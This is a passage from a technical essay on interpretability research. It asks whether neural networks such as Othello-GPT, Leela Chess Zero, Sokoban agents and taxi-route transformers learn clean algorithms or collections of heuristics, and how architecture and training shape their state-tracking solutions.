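These experiments show that the network represents the board, but not how it computes that representation. A programmer would store the board and update it after every move, using a short loop that works for all 64 squares. The loop would look outwards from the new disc in eight directions and flip the opponent's discs it traps. Othello-GPT can't run that loop from the first move to the last in a single forward pass because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, it would need one layer per move. It has eight layers, and a game can have 60 moves.

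One part of the task, telling empty squares from occupied ones, has a simple solution. A square that has received a disc never becomes empty again, so the network only needs to track which symbols have occurred. Attention heads in the first layer collect this information from the earlier moves, and a probe can then distinguish the two kinds of square with 98.9% accuracy.

Ownership is harder. In 2024 other researchers traced the neurons that set it in the same network and found rules tied to particular squares. For example, if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron in the second layer roughly pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is right for C4 when the disc on A4 traps the discs on B4 and C4 against another opponent disc on D4. It can be wrong when D4 is empty and the opponent played A4 to trap discs in another direction, because C4 then keeps its old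 colour. When the rule misfires, later layers correct the mistake, so the network takes longer to identify the right owner.

This neuron doesn't apply the rule to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. Other neurons have to handle C4 when the opponent plays C1, F7 or any other square in line with it. Suppose that positive numbers mean "mine", and that in one position three rules contribute −2, −1 and +4 to the direction for C4, for a total of +1. In another position, five different rules might also add up to +1. A probe and the later layers that use the square get the same value in both cases. The representation is clean because all the rules for a square contribute to the same direction, though the rules may be numerous, local and sometimes wrong.

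A model can therefore compute a clean representation through untidy steps, even though both belong to Marr's algorithmic level. The editing experiments can't reveal whether untidy steps or a tidy loop produced the total for C4, because they overwrite that total and test only what happens afterwards.

The network also seems to work out legal moves from the board case by case. A move on a given square is legal if any of 15 to 18 line patterns is present, for a total of 1,036 patterns across the board. The researchers found 610 neurons in the second half of the network that each detect, almost without error, a group of patterns that make one particular move legal. Removing such a neuron from the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average, so the network doesn't rely heavily on any one of them.

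Othello-GPT mostly computes the state of the board first and then the legal moves, and each step resembles a bag of heuristics. The evidence is weaker for the first step, where it consists of a few worked examples and the fact that the network revises its estimates of the squares up and down from layer to layer. The researchers said they couldn't rule out a compact algorithm running alongside the heuristics.

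Language models of different designs all seem to learn the board layout when trained on Othello. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven such models and recovered the layout from all of them with up to 99% accuracy. The models had also learned similar board features. These results don't show whether the models compute the board in similar ways.

### Looking ahead in chess

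Tracking a board requires only the moves already made, but choosing a good chess move also depends on what could happen next. A network could account for this by computing possible future moves or by detecting promising patterns in the current position.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for internal representations of future moves in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. The full engine combines a neural network with a search program, but they studied only the network, which proposes a move after one forward pass. The network is a 15-layer transformer that handles each of the 64 squares the way a language model handles a position in a text, so researchers can examine the activations for one square at a time.

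A test of whether the chess network Leela looks ahead started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though that move doesn't involve h4.

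Jenner and colleagues tested this by activation patching. They made a small change to each position that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's, then copied the resulting activations into the original run one square at a time. They measured how much each patch changed the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. Patching the square where the third move ends lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average in layer 10, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. They compared this with the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination. Its average effect was 0.55, which would reduce 50% only to 37%.

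They also found that one attention head in layer 12 often moves this information from the third move's destination to the first move's. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting only this pair's weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the other 4,095 together. Other heads follow the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When the third move was a rook move, for instance, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of that move's destination. Interventions of this kind lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions. A probe given the first move's destination predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of Leela.

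A large stock of patterns might produce some of these results. For example, the pattern "a knight sacrifice on g6 works if a rook can reach h4" also makes h4 important. The heads for each type of piece make this explanation less plausible, because they look like a general way to work out what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet. But Jenner and colleagues don't claim to know the whole algorithm, and they didn't test whether Leela compares several lines of play, as a search program does. They also chose puzzles that favour look-ahead. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply ends on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest.

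Looking two moves ahead along one line isn't a clean algorithm for chess, since it doesn't guarantee the best move. It does resemble one in that the choice of the first move depends on a result about the third. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors (preferences for certain moves) override look-ahead in a chess network, so a network can contain a look-ahead mechanism and still play a different move from the one that mechanism selects.

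### Plans for pushing boxes

The best evidence of a search procedure comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around walls onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game by trial and reward, with no built-in component for predicting the results of its actions. The network is recurrent, feeding its activations back into itself three times before every move. Each of its three layers has an 8 × 8 grid of activations that matches the level, with 32 numbers per square.

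Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the picture of the level. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and sometimes changed when a wall blocked the way. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the network were using the time to improve a plan.

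They then tried to change the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally takes the short one. To the activations for squares on the short route they added the probe's vector for "never", and at the start of the long route they added the vector for the required direction. An intervention counted as a success if the network solved the level by the long route:

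| Route changed | With the probes' vectors | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own path | 90% to 99% | 28% to 34% |
| The path of a box | 56% to 81% | 4% to 32% |

The ranges cover the three layers. These effects are large, though the 200 levels of each kind came from rotating and reflecting 25 designs. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples that Bush and colleagues describe.

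Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explained part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* by reading the weights of a similar network. Certain channels of its activations store the plan. Each channel represents one direction, and a high value at a square means that a box there will move in that direction. Small grids of weights, called kernels, extend the path to the next square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same kernels pass back along the path, erasing its last few steps so that another route can develop.

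This procedure is much closer to a clean algorithm than the rules for C4 in Othello-GPT. It takes a few sentences to state, and each step uses the result of the one before. This is partly because the network is convolutional and applies the same kernel at every square, so a rule learned in one corner also works in the others. Othello-GPT has no such sharing between squares, so it has to learn each case separately. Taufeeque and colleagues describe their reverse-engineering as partial, so the rest of the network may be less tidy.

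### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Probes and edits test whether a network has some representation of its world, but not whether that representation is reliable enough to handle every legal move or route. Vafa and colleagues designed tests of this reliability and applied them to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan.

The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way connections. Each training example gives a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, a second from 31 million routes that were shortest under slightly altered street lengths, and a third from 91 million random walks. All three scored very well on the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their top predictions were legal turns, and the first model found the true shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time.

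The new tests compare whole continuations instead of single turns. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, anything that can follow one can follow the other. The compression score measures how well a model respects this. If two routes lead to different situations, some continuations must be legal after one but not the other, and distinction recall is the share of these that the model gets right. Vafa and colleagues also introduced detours, by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones and checking whether it still reached the destination by a valid route:

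| | Shortest routes | Altered shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Detour at 1% of turns | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Detour at 10% of turns | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Detour at 75% of turns | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The drop from 99% to 69% suggests that the first model failed almost every time a route included a detour. The shortest routes average about 38 turns, and with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, a route of that length has a 0.99³⁸, or 68%, chance of having none. The model had learned to follow good routes but not to recover from wrong turns, which its training data never contained.

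The random-walk model performed far better, but Vafa and colleagues concluded that its map was incoherent too. When they reconstructed the street map implied by its routes, they had to include streets that pointed the wrong way or passed over other streets. Random errors didn't seem to explain this, because when they added errors to true routes at the model's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to Manhattan.

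### A good map and a weak sense of position

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's activations and reached a different conclusion. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy when the taxi was there. For intersections they hadn't used to train the probes, they could also recover which intersection each move leads to in 89% of cases.

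The model uses this map. In one test, Beckmann and colleagues chose two intersections, each one move from the destination but in different directions. They put the taxi at the first, subtracted its vector from the activations and added the vector for the second. The model then chose the right move for the second intersection in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 0% when the activations were not edited and 8% with the vectors of random intersections. They also found a "goal compass", a circular representation of the direction to the destination. Without it, the model still made legal moves but rarely reached distant destinations.

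They attribute the errors to superposition. The model represents 4,516 intersections mostly in 244 dimensions, and the average angle between an intersection's vector and its nearest neighbour is 48°. Since cos 48° ≈ 0.67, a strong signal for one intersection is also a fairly strong signal for the other. Normally the signal for the correct intersection is still stronger. But the tests often put the taxi late in a long ride and far from its destination, which almost never happens in training. The signal for its true position then weakens, and the model may choose a move that is legal only at some other intersection.

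Strengthening the model's representation of the correct position throughout each ride partly supports this explanation. Rides without illegal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, successful rides with detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression from 0.52 to 0.69. If a lost position were the only problem, the last two figures should have risen further. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues examined for compression, the model correctly represented both routes as ending at the same intersection. It still failed 94 of those pairs, mainly because the continuations led into difficult territory. The compression score therefore doesn't isolate whether the model recognizes that two routes end in the same place.

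Their reply doesn't hold for the other two models. By the same standard, they could identify only 13% of intersections in the model trained on shortest routes and 17% in the one trained on altered routes. Vafa and colleagues had identified the taxi's position with over 90% accuracy in both, but they averaged over rides, so busy intersections can dominate the result. The internal evidence therefore also supports the charge that these two models lack a coherent map.

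### Orbits without gravity

A further test is whether a network can apply what it has learned to a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, compare this to the step from Kepler, who described planetary orbits, to Newton, whose laws explained them and much else. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999.

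They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces as examples, and the predictions for the rest were poor. They repeated this with the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to summarise the network's predictions. On five samples of solar systems it returned five different formulas, all meaningless, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same program found Newton's law when it was given predictions from a model that had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had piecemeal heuristics in place of one law.

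The experiment shows that a network can predict orbits very well and still predict forces poorly, but it is weaker evidence about how the network predicts orbits. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit is close to a simple ellipse, which a network can extend without representing force. A light planet's orbit also hardly depends on its own mass, though the force on it is proportional to that mass, so the training data contain little of the information needed to predict force. The missing information about mass can't be the whole explanation, since three of the five formulas leave out distance too. The five odd formulas also don't establish that the network has five laws, because a program that looks for a neat formula in poor predictions may return a different one for every sample.

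Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network on a few examples and checked whether it treated different move lists the same way when they led to the same board. A transformer that had already learned Othello scored 0.70, no better than one starting from random weights, which scored 0.71. It was worse at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.62 against 0.84. Vafa and colleagues found that networks tend to group together boards with the same legal moves.

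Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar vectors. That model also has an accurate map, and the grouping even makes its errors less harmful, since a model that confuses two such intersections still makes a legal turn. So a network that groups positions by legal moves can have a world model. But the poor results after further training still suggest that a network can represent its world well for one purpose without making that representation easy to reuse.

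### Why the results differ

Training data account for much of the difference. The random-walk taxi model and the one trained on altered shortest routes have the same 1.5-billion-parameter architecture, but only the first learned an accurate map. Similarly, in their 2024 tests, Vafa and colleagues found that the Othello-GPT trained on random games recognised when different openings led to the same board, while a version trained on championship games usually failed to. Random moves create situations where a shortcut based on sensible play gives the wrong answer. However, the random datasets were also much larger, with 20 million games against about 140,000 in Othello and three times as many routes in Manhattan, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

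Architecture also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that extra layers greatly improved performance on the taxi task, while wider layers made almost no difference. Beckmann and colleagues found that a narrow model with 48 layers completed 77.5% of its rides with detours, compared with 63.1% for the much larger original, although the two had similar maps. Training the network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn also helped somewhat, raising the share of street connections the researchers could recover from 82% to 95%.

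A network must represent at least what its task requires. Predicting legal moves in Othello is nearly impossible without tracking the colours of the discs, at least in the middle of a game, so training produces a representation of the board. But a network can predict an elliptical orbit without representing the force that causes it, and it can follow a shortest route without representing the streets that no shortest route uses.

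Finally, the tests measure different things. The random-walk taxi model passes when researchers test whether it contains a map they can find and edit, but partly fails when they test its behaviour on long, unfamiliar rides. Both results are correct. An engineer who wants to rely on the model for directions should give more weight to the second, while someone who wants to repair it needs the first, because a model that loses track of its location needs a different fix from one that has no map.

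## How architecture and training shape the solution

Othello-GPT has too few layers to update its board one move at a time, so its architecture ruled out the obvious procedure for following a game. Predicting what kind of procedure a network contains therefore requires knowing which procedures its architecture can implement and which of those training favours. Artificial networks also allow a more direct test of Ramachandran's claim that hardware reshapes the problem a brain solves, because researchers can change a network's architecture and retrain it on the same task, which they can't do with a visual cortex.

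### A fixed number of steps

Most of this research uses state tracking. A system starts in some state, each input changes the state, and the network has to report the state after every input. In symbols,

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where q is the state, x is the input and δ is the rule for updating. A device that works this way with a limited number of states is a finite automaton. Examples include a light switch and a row of cups that someone keeps rearranging.

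A recurrent network matches this formula directly. It keeps an internal state and updates it with the same weights at every input, so 100 inputs produce 100 successive updates. A transformer processes all the inputs at once. Each position can read from earlier positions, but only what the previous layer computed there. The number of successive steps in one forward pass therefore depends on the number of layers, not on the length of the input.

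Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, asked how a transformer can follow an automaton for far more inputs than it has layers. Their answer is that it can combine the changes instead of computing each state. Suppose three cups stand in the order ABC and someone makes four moves:

1. Swap the first and second cups.
2. Swap the second and third cups.
3. Swap the first and third cups.
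4. Move every cup one place to the right, with the last cup going to the front.

Following the moves one at a time takes four steps and gives BAC, BCA, ACB and finally BAC. But moves 1 and 2 together shift every cup one place to the left, with the first going to the end. Moves 3 and 4 together swap the second and third cups. Combining these two results gives a single move, swapping the first and second cups, which turns ABC into BAC.

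The pairwise method takes two rounds, because it can combine both pairs at the same time without using the cups' positions. Each further round doubles the number of moves it covers. Seven rounds cover up to 2⁷ = 128 moves, which is enough for 100.

The same method works for every finite automaton. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can simulate any of them for T inputs with a depth proportional to log T. They call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than T. These shortcuts are exact, and they don't rely on a table of answers, which would need 2¹⁰⁰ entries for a light switch that is either pressed or not pressed at each of 100 steps.

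### When counting is enough

Some automata need even fewer steps. To determine whether a light is on, a network only has to count the presses of its switch and check whether the total is odd or even, a property called parity. If 1 means a press and 0 means no press, the sequence 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 contains five presses, so a light that started off is now on. One attention layer can add up the presses, and a multi-layer perceptron can then determine the parity.

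Counting works here because the order of the presses doesn't matter. Order does matter for the cups, since move 1 and then move 2 gives BCA, while the reverse gives CAB. But a more elaborate count is still enough for three cups. The network tracks whether the number of swaps so far is odd, which determines whether each rotation counts forwards or backwards.

Liu and colleagues proved that transformers can simulate any solvable automaton with a depth that doesn't grow with the length of the input. Roughly, these are the automata that break down into counters that roll over and memory cells that an input can reset. An automaton that tracks the order of five objects as they are rearranged doesn't break down this way. No transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can simulate it on inputs of every length, unless two classes of circuit that most computer scientists believe to be different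 are the same. Even for solvable automata, the width in the proof's general construction grows exponentially with the number of states.

Pairwise combination is a clean algorithm by the tests of length, range and dependence, though a network with a fixed number of layers can run it only up to a certain input length. The counting method is harder to classify. Adding up the presses is a general step, but an ordinary multi-layer perceptron has no general way to tell odd numbers from even ones, so in Liu and colleagues' construction it memorises an answer for each count.

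### What training finds

A proof that a solution can be constructed doesn't show that training will find it, as *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out about a related theorem. Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, including the one that tracks rearrangements of five objects, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. Harder automata needed more layers. Training was unstable, and some runs lost accuracy as it continued.

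Despite the high scores, accuracy on parity fell when presses were more or less common than in training, and it was lower for sequences with unusual numbers of presses. A memorised table of counts would produce this pattern. Only about one in a thousand random 100-input sequences contains more than 65 presses, so the network has little chance to learn whether 70 is odd. The networks also failed on sequences longer than those in training. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, remained perfectly accurate in both tests.

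Liu and colleagues didn't claim to know which shortcuts their networks had learned. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined the internals of language models, mainly Pythia and GPT-2 models of various sizes, that they had trained to report the arrangement of three or five objects after each of 100 shuffles. They compared the models with four candidate algorithms, including following the shuffles one at a time and combining them in pairs.

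One of their tests was a form of activation patching. They changed the first shuffle in a sequence, then restored the original activations for the first few positions at one layer. If this brought back the original answer, those positions still held the information about the first shuffle. They found that the distance this information had moved doubled with each layer, as it does in the pairwise method. In the one-at-a-time method, it moves forward by only one position per layer.

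Some models seemed to use pairwise combination alone. Others first worked out the parity of the final arrangement, using attention heads that focus on odd shuffles (those that take an odd number of swaps), and then used pairwise combination to work out the rest of the answer. In the cup example, three of the four moves are swaps and the rotation is even, so the final order must be BAC, ACB or CBA. Parity is an exact rule but only a heuristic for the whole task, because it rules out half of the arrangements without choosing among the others. Li and colleagues found no sign of the one-at-a-time method or of a method that computes the whole answer at a fixed depth.

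Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to about the length used in training, so their scores at those lengths don't distinguish them. On longer sequences, the models without the parity heuristic generally stayed accurate for longer. The models with the heuristic still got the parity right after they began to get the arrangement wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that these models combine the remaining information in a brittle way, perhaps partly from memory. They caution that their tests can rule algorithms out but can't prove that a model follows the one that remains.

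Chance played a large part in which mechanism a model learned. Changing only the order of the training data could switch it. The model's design and starting weights also mattered, while size made little difference. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two mechanisms. Pythia models tended to learn pairwise combination if they had already been trained on ordinary text, and the mechanism with the parity heuristic if they hadn't. Li and colleagues could also steer a model toward the parity heuristic by first training it to predict only parity. This worked even on a pretrained Pythia model that would otherwise have learned pairwise combination.

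### Exact answers to an easier problem

Smaller transformers may never learn more than the easy part of a task. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained four-layer transformers from random weights on several groups, including the 12 even shuffles of four objects. These shuffles fall into three classes of four. On inputs 17 to 100, one network predicted the right class 99.96% of the time but the exact shuffle only 24.98% of the time, because its predictions within a class were almost uniform.

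The class of the combined shuffle depends only on how many times each input occurred, not on the order. Zhang and Li found that reordering the earlier inputs barely changed their networks' predictions on this kind of task. They also proved that, for long random sequences, a method that ignores order can't do much better than naming the class and guessing within it. The networks had therefore found a nearly exact solution to an easier problem, which at Marr's computational level is a different function from the one the researchers set.

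More training helped little. After five million updates on all 24 shuffles of four objects, a transformer identified the exact state at least 75% of the time only for the first nine inputs. Later in the sequence, it got the parity right 99.67% of the time but did no better than chance at choosing among the 12 shuffles with that parity. Depth may be part of the reason, since four layers of pairwise combination cover only 16 inputs. Zhang and Li also found that the training signals for distinguishing shuffles of the same parity largely cancelled out when averaged over examples, but they couldn't establish that this limited the networks.

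Recurrent networks with the same number of parameters did better. Zhang and Li trained six at suitable learning rates on the 60 even shuffles of five objects, and all six learned to track the state almost exactly, though one later lost this ability. Each first went through a stage where it could narrow the state to three possibilities. During that stage, Zhang and Li copied a few directions of one network's internal state from one sequence into another. The network's later predictions followed the copied state, updated by the new inputs, at least 90% of the time. It was therefore carrying a partial state forward and updating it, much as an automaton does.

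*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) reports that transformers, unlike recurrent networks, shared almost nothing between what they learned for sequences of different lengths, so they had to learn each length separately. They also needed far more data than recurrent networks as sequences got longer. Even if the transformer's solution for each length is exact, together these solutions are a list of cases that doesn't cover untrained lengths.

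### Changing the hardware

Small differences in design can decide whether a network is able to track a state at all. Some modern recurrent networks update their memory by multiplying it by a factor at each input. To track a light switch, such a network can start with the value 1 and multiply by −1 at every press. If 1 means a press and 0 means no press, the sequence 1 0 1 1 gives −1, −1, 1 and −1. A network can't use this method if its factor can't be negative.

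*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) compared a recurrent network of this kind, whose factors could range from −1 to 1, with a transformer. Each had 280 million parameters, and the researchers trained both on code that rearranges five objects and only occasionally reveals the result. In all five runs, the recurrent network tracked the state perfectly and continued to do so on longer sequences, while the transformer didn't learn the task. The recurrent network relied mostly on one component in its twelfth layer. Accuracy fell when the researchers restricted that component's factors, but not when they did the same to the others in the layer.

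Rounding can affect which functions a network can compute, even though engineers would normally treat it as a detail of the implementation level. An earlier theorem showed that recurrent networks of this type cannot track parity without negative factors, but it assumed exact arithmetic. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) constructs a network without negative factors that tracks parity by relying on rounding errors.

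Researchers can also give a transformer extra steps. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, built one in which the later layers receive their own output from the previous token, so the number of successive steps grows with the input. When tracking five objects over sequences eight times as long as in training, it got the final state right 97% of the time, compared with under 1% for an ordinary transformer. Letting the network feed its output back only once every four tokens hurt rearranging much more than counting, as the theory suggests. Its accuracy on 64 swaps of five objects fell from 100% to 20%, but its accuracy on the parity of 64 bits was still 99%.

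*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) finds that recurrence helps models generalize to longer sequences only with suitable representations of the operations and their positions. Even then, accuracy approaches chance when the sequences are much longer.

These experiments support Ramachandran's premise about limited hardware, but not the inference that a network with limited hardware therefore learns a collection of heuristics. A transformer that can't update a state 100 times in a row may instead learn pairwise combination, another clean algorithm that is just as exact over the lengths it covers.

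### The cheaper circuit

When an architecture can express several solutions, training has to favour one. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* proposes that weight decay makes the choice in modular addition, where networks first memorise answers and much later switch to the rotation method. Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

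Here α sets the strength of the penalty. Even after a network gets every training example right, it can reduce the prediction loss by becoming more confident, which usually requires larger weights. The paper calls a circuit efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. Training can then lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

A memorising circuit needs more weight for every example it stores, while a general circuit needs the same weight however many examples there are. As a rough illustration, suppose memorising needs 2 units of weight per example and the rotation method needs 2,000 units in total. Memorising then needs less weight below 1,000 examples, and the rotation method needs less above that. The paper calls this crossover point the critical dataset size.

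The researchers confirmed an unusual prediction of this account, that a network can lose a general solution through further training on too few examples. They trained networks on the whole table for addition modulo 113 until the networks had learned the general solution, then continued training on a small part of the same table. When that part was below the critical size, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell almost to zero. Every example was correct and had appeared in the earlier training, but the networks still lost the clean algorithm because memorising had become more efficient. As predicted, the strength of weight decay did not affect the final accuracy.

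Near the critical training set size, a network can also settle into a mixture of the two circuits. The researchers trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 of the 12,769 pairs, and at least six ended with middling accuracy on new pairs, including one that got 83%.

The theory is incomplete, as its authors admit, because grokking also occurs without weight decay. They suspect gradient descent has another bias with a similar effect. The theory also considers only two kinds of circuit, while language models can learn rules of every degree of generality, and this is a more serious limit for the dispute over heuristics. A rule that covers 95% of cases, plus a short list of exceptions, may need smaller weights than a procedure that covers them all. With enough data, efficiency favours general solutions over memorising, but not always a clean algorithm over a good set of heuristics.

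### Tidy computation in shared units

Limited size also affects how readable a solution is, because it leads to superposition, in which features share units.

Suppose a layer has two units but must represent three features, A, B and C, which rarely occur together. It can place them 120° apart:

| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

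The next layer can detect A by reading unit 1 and treating negative totals as zero. It can detect B by adding −0.5 times unit 1 to 0.87 times unit 2, which gives about 1 for B and −0.5 for A or C. Each detector is right whenever only one feature is present. But unit 1 responds to all three features, and its weight into the detector for B suggests a connection between A and B that has no role in the task. The computation is orderly but slightly unreliable, because when A and B occur together, unit 1 has the value 0.5 and the signal for A is only half as strong.

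Some of the apparent mess in real networks may come from the methods used to analyze them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that a language model's circuits can be described about as compactly with single neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder, so neurons may be less tangled than many researchers assumed.

Interpretability tools can also make a clean algorithm look like a collection of heuristics. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines the kind of replacement model that Lindsey and colleagues used on Claude. In a small network with a known mechanism, such a model could rewrite a computation of several dependent steps as a sum of separate one-step rules while still matching the network's outputs. This doesn't show that the same thing happened with Claude's addition, but it is a reason not to rely on that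 tool alone to decide whether a model's steps depend on one another.

### Networks with few connections

If shared units hide the mechanism, another option is to train networks that are less likely to share them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained.

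They tested these models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that still performed well when everything outside it was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with the same overall loss. The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One unit detects an opening mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

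Another task is to close a list with one bracket if it is flat and two if it is nested. Gao and colleagues found that the model uses an easily readable heuristic. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens and compares the average with a threshold. With 20 tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 0.05 and two give 0.10, so a threshold of 0.07 separates them. With 50 tokens, two open brackets give only 0.04, so the method fails. The researchers predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it on long lists. They also fooled the model by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list.

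Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both in training and in use. For a given number of nonzero weights, a wider network is more capable and easier to interpret, but Gao and colleagues haven't been able to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models to match the best ordinary ones.

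It is unclear whether sparse training reveals how ordinary networks work or produces a different kind of network. The bracket failure is evidence for the first possibility, since ordinary networks of similar ability also failed on long lists. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an existing ordinary network. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary network became more likely to produce the other mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. But they had trained the sparse model to match the ordinary one, so a successful translation doesn't show that an ordinary network uses the same small circuit.

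*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) provides some evidence that sparse transformers learn different solutions from ordinary ones. It finds that people can explain many single weights in sparse transformers, which isn't true of ordinary ones. Superposition could account for this if both kinds of network perform the same computation and only the ordinary one spreads it over shared units. However, limiting connections also changes which solutions are easy to implement, so it may change the algorithm as well as its readability.

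The small circuits may also not accurately describe even the sparse models. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* repeated the experiment on other tasks and again found smaller circuits in most cases. But the same search also found a circuit of about 30 units for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. In another test, a sparse model chose the right pronoun in 81% of sentences with two names of the same gender, while many of the circuits supposed to explain it failed on nearly all of them. The author blames the search method, not sparse training. He also set removed units to zero instead of to their average, which gave smaller circuits but, he suspects, less accurate ones.

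### Algorithms in written reasoning

A language model can get around its depth limit by writing out intermediate steps. After each forward pass, it adds a token to the text and reads it back in the next pass, so a long answer involves many more successive steps than a single pass does. Given the four cup moves, the model can write BAC, BCA, ACB and BAC, so each pass only has to apply one move to the previous arrangement.

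Liu and colleagues tested a version of this by training transformers to write down intermediate states and concentrate on recent tokens. Like the LSTM, these transformers stayed accurate on parity when presses became more or less common and when sequences grew longer. They had the same number of layers as before but now stored the state in the text they wrote.

In this case the clean algorithm is in the text, and the individual passes may work in some other way. With three cups, there are six arrangements and six moves, so a network could memorise all 36 possible updates. With five objects, the table would have 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries, and a set of heuristics might replace most of it. Someone who studied a single pass would therefore find a table or a set of heuristics, even though the text as a whole follows a procedure that works for any number of moves.

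A model that follows a correct algorithm in its written text can still fail on long problems, because the heuristics behind each step occasionally give wrong results. If each step is right 99% of the time and mistakes are independent, all of 100 steps are right only about 37% of the time. With 99.9% accuracy per step, this rises to about 90%.

This makes benchmark scores even harder to interpret. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tests models on four kinds of update to a program's variables. Its authors report that leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models handle the first two well, but get worse on the other two as sequences grow longer:

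| Kind of update | Example | Leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Set a value once | x is always 4 | Good |
| Replace a value | x was 4 and is now 2 | Good |
| Change a value using itself | add 5 to x | Worse on longer sequences |
| Move values between variables | swap x and y | Worse on longer sequences |

Accuracy falls almost to zero on the hardest problems. Many mechanisms could cause this, including a shortcut that works only up to a limited length and a step-by-step procedure whose errors accumulate. The high scores on the first two kinds of problem don't distinguish between mechanisms either, since pairwise combination, a memorised table and written updates could all produce them.

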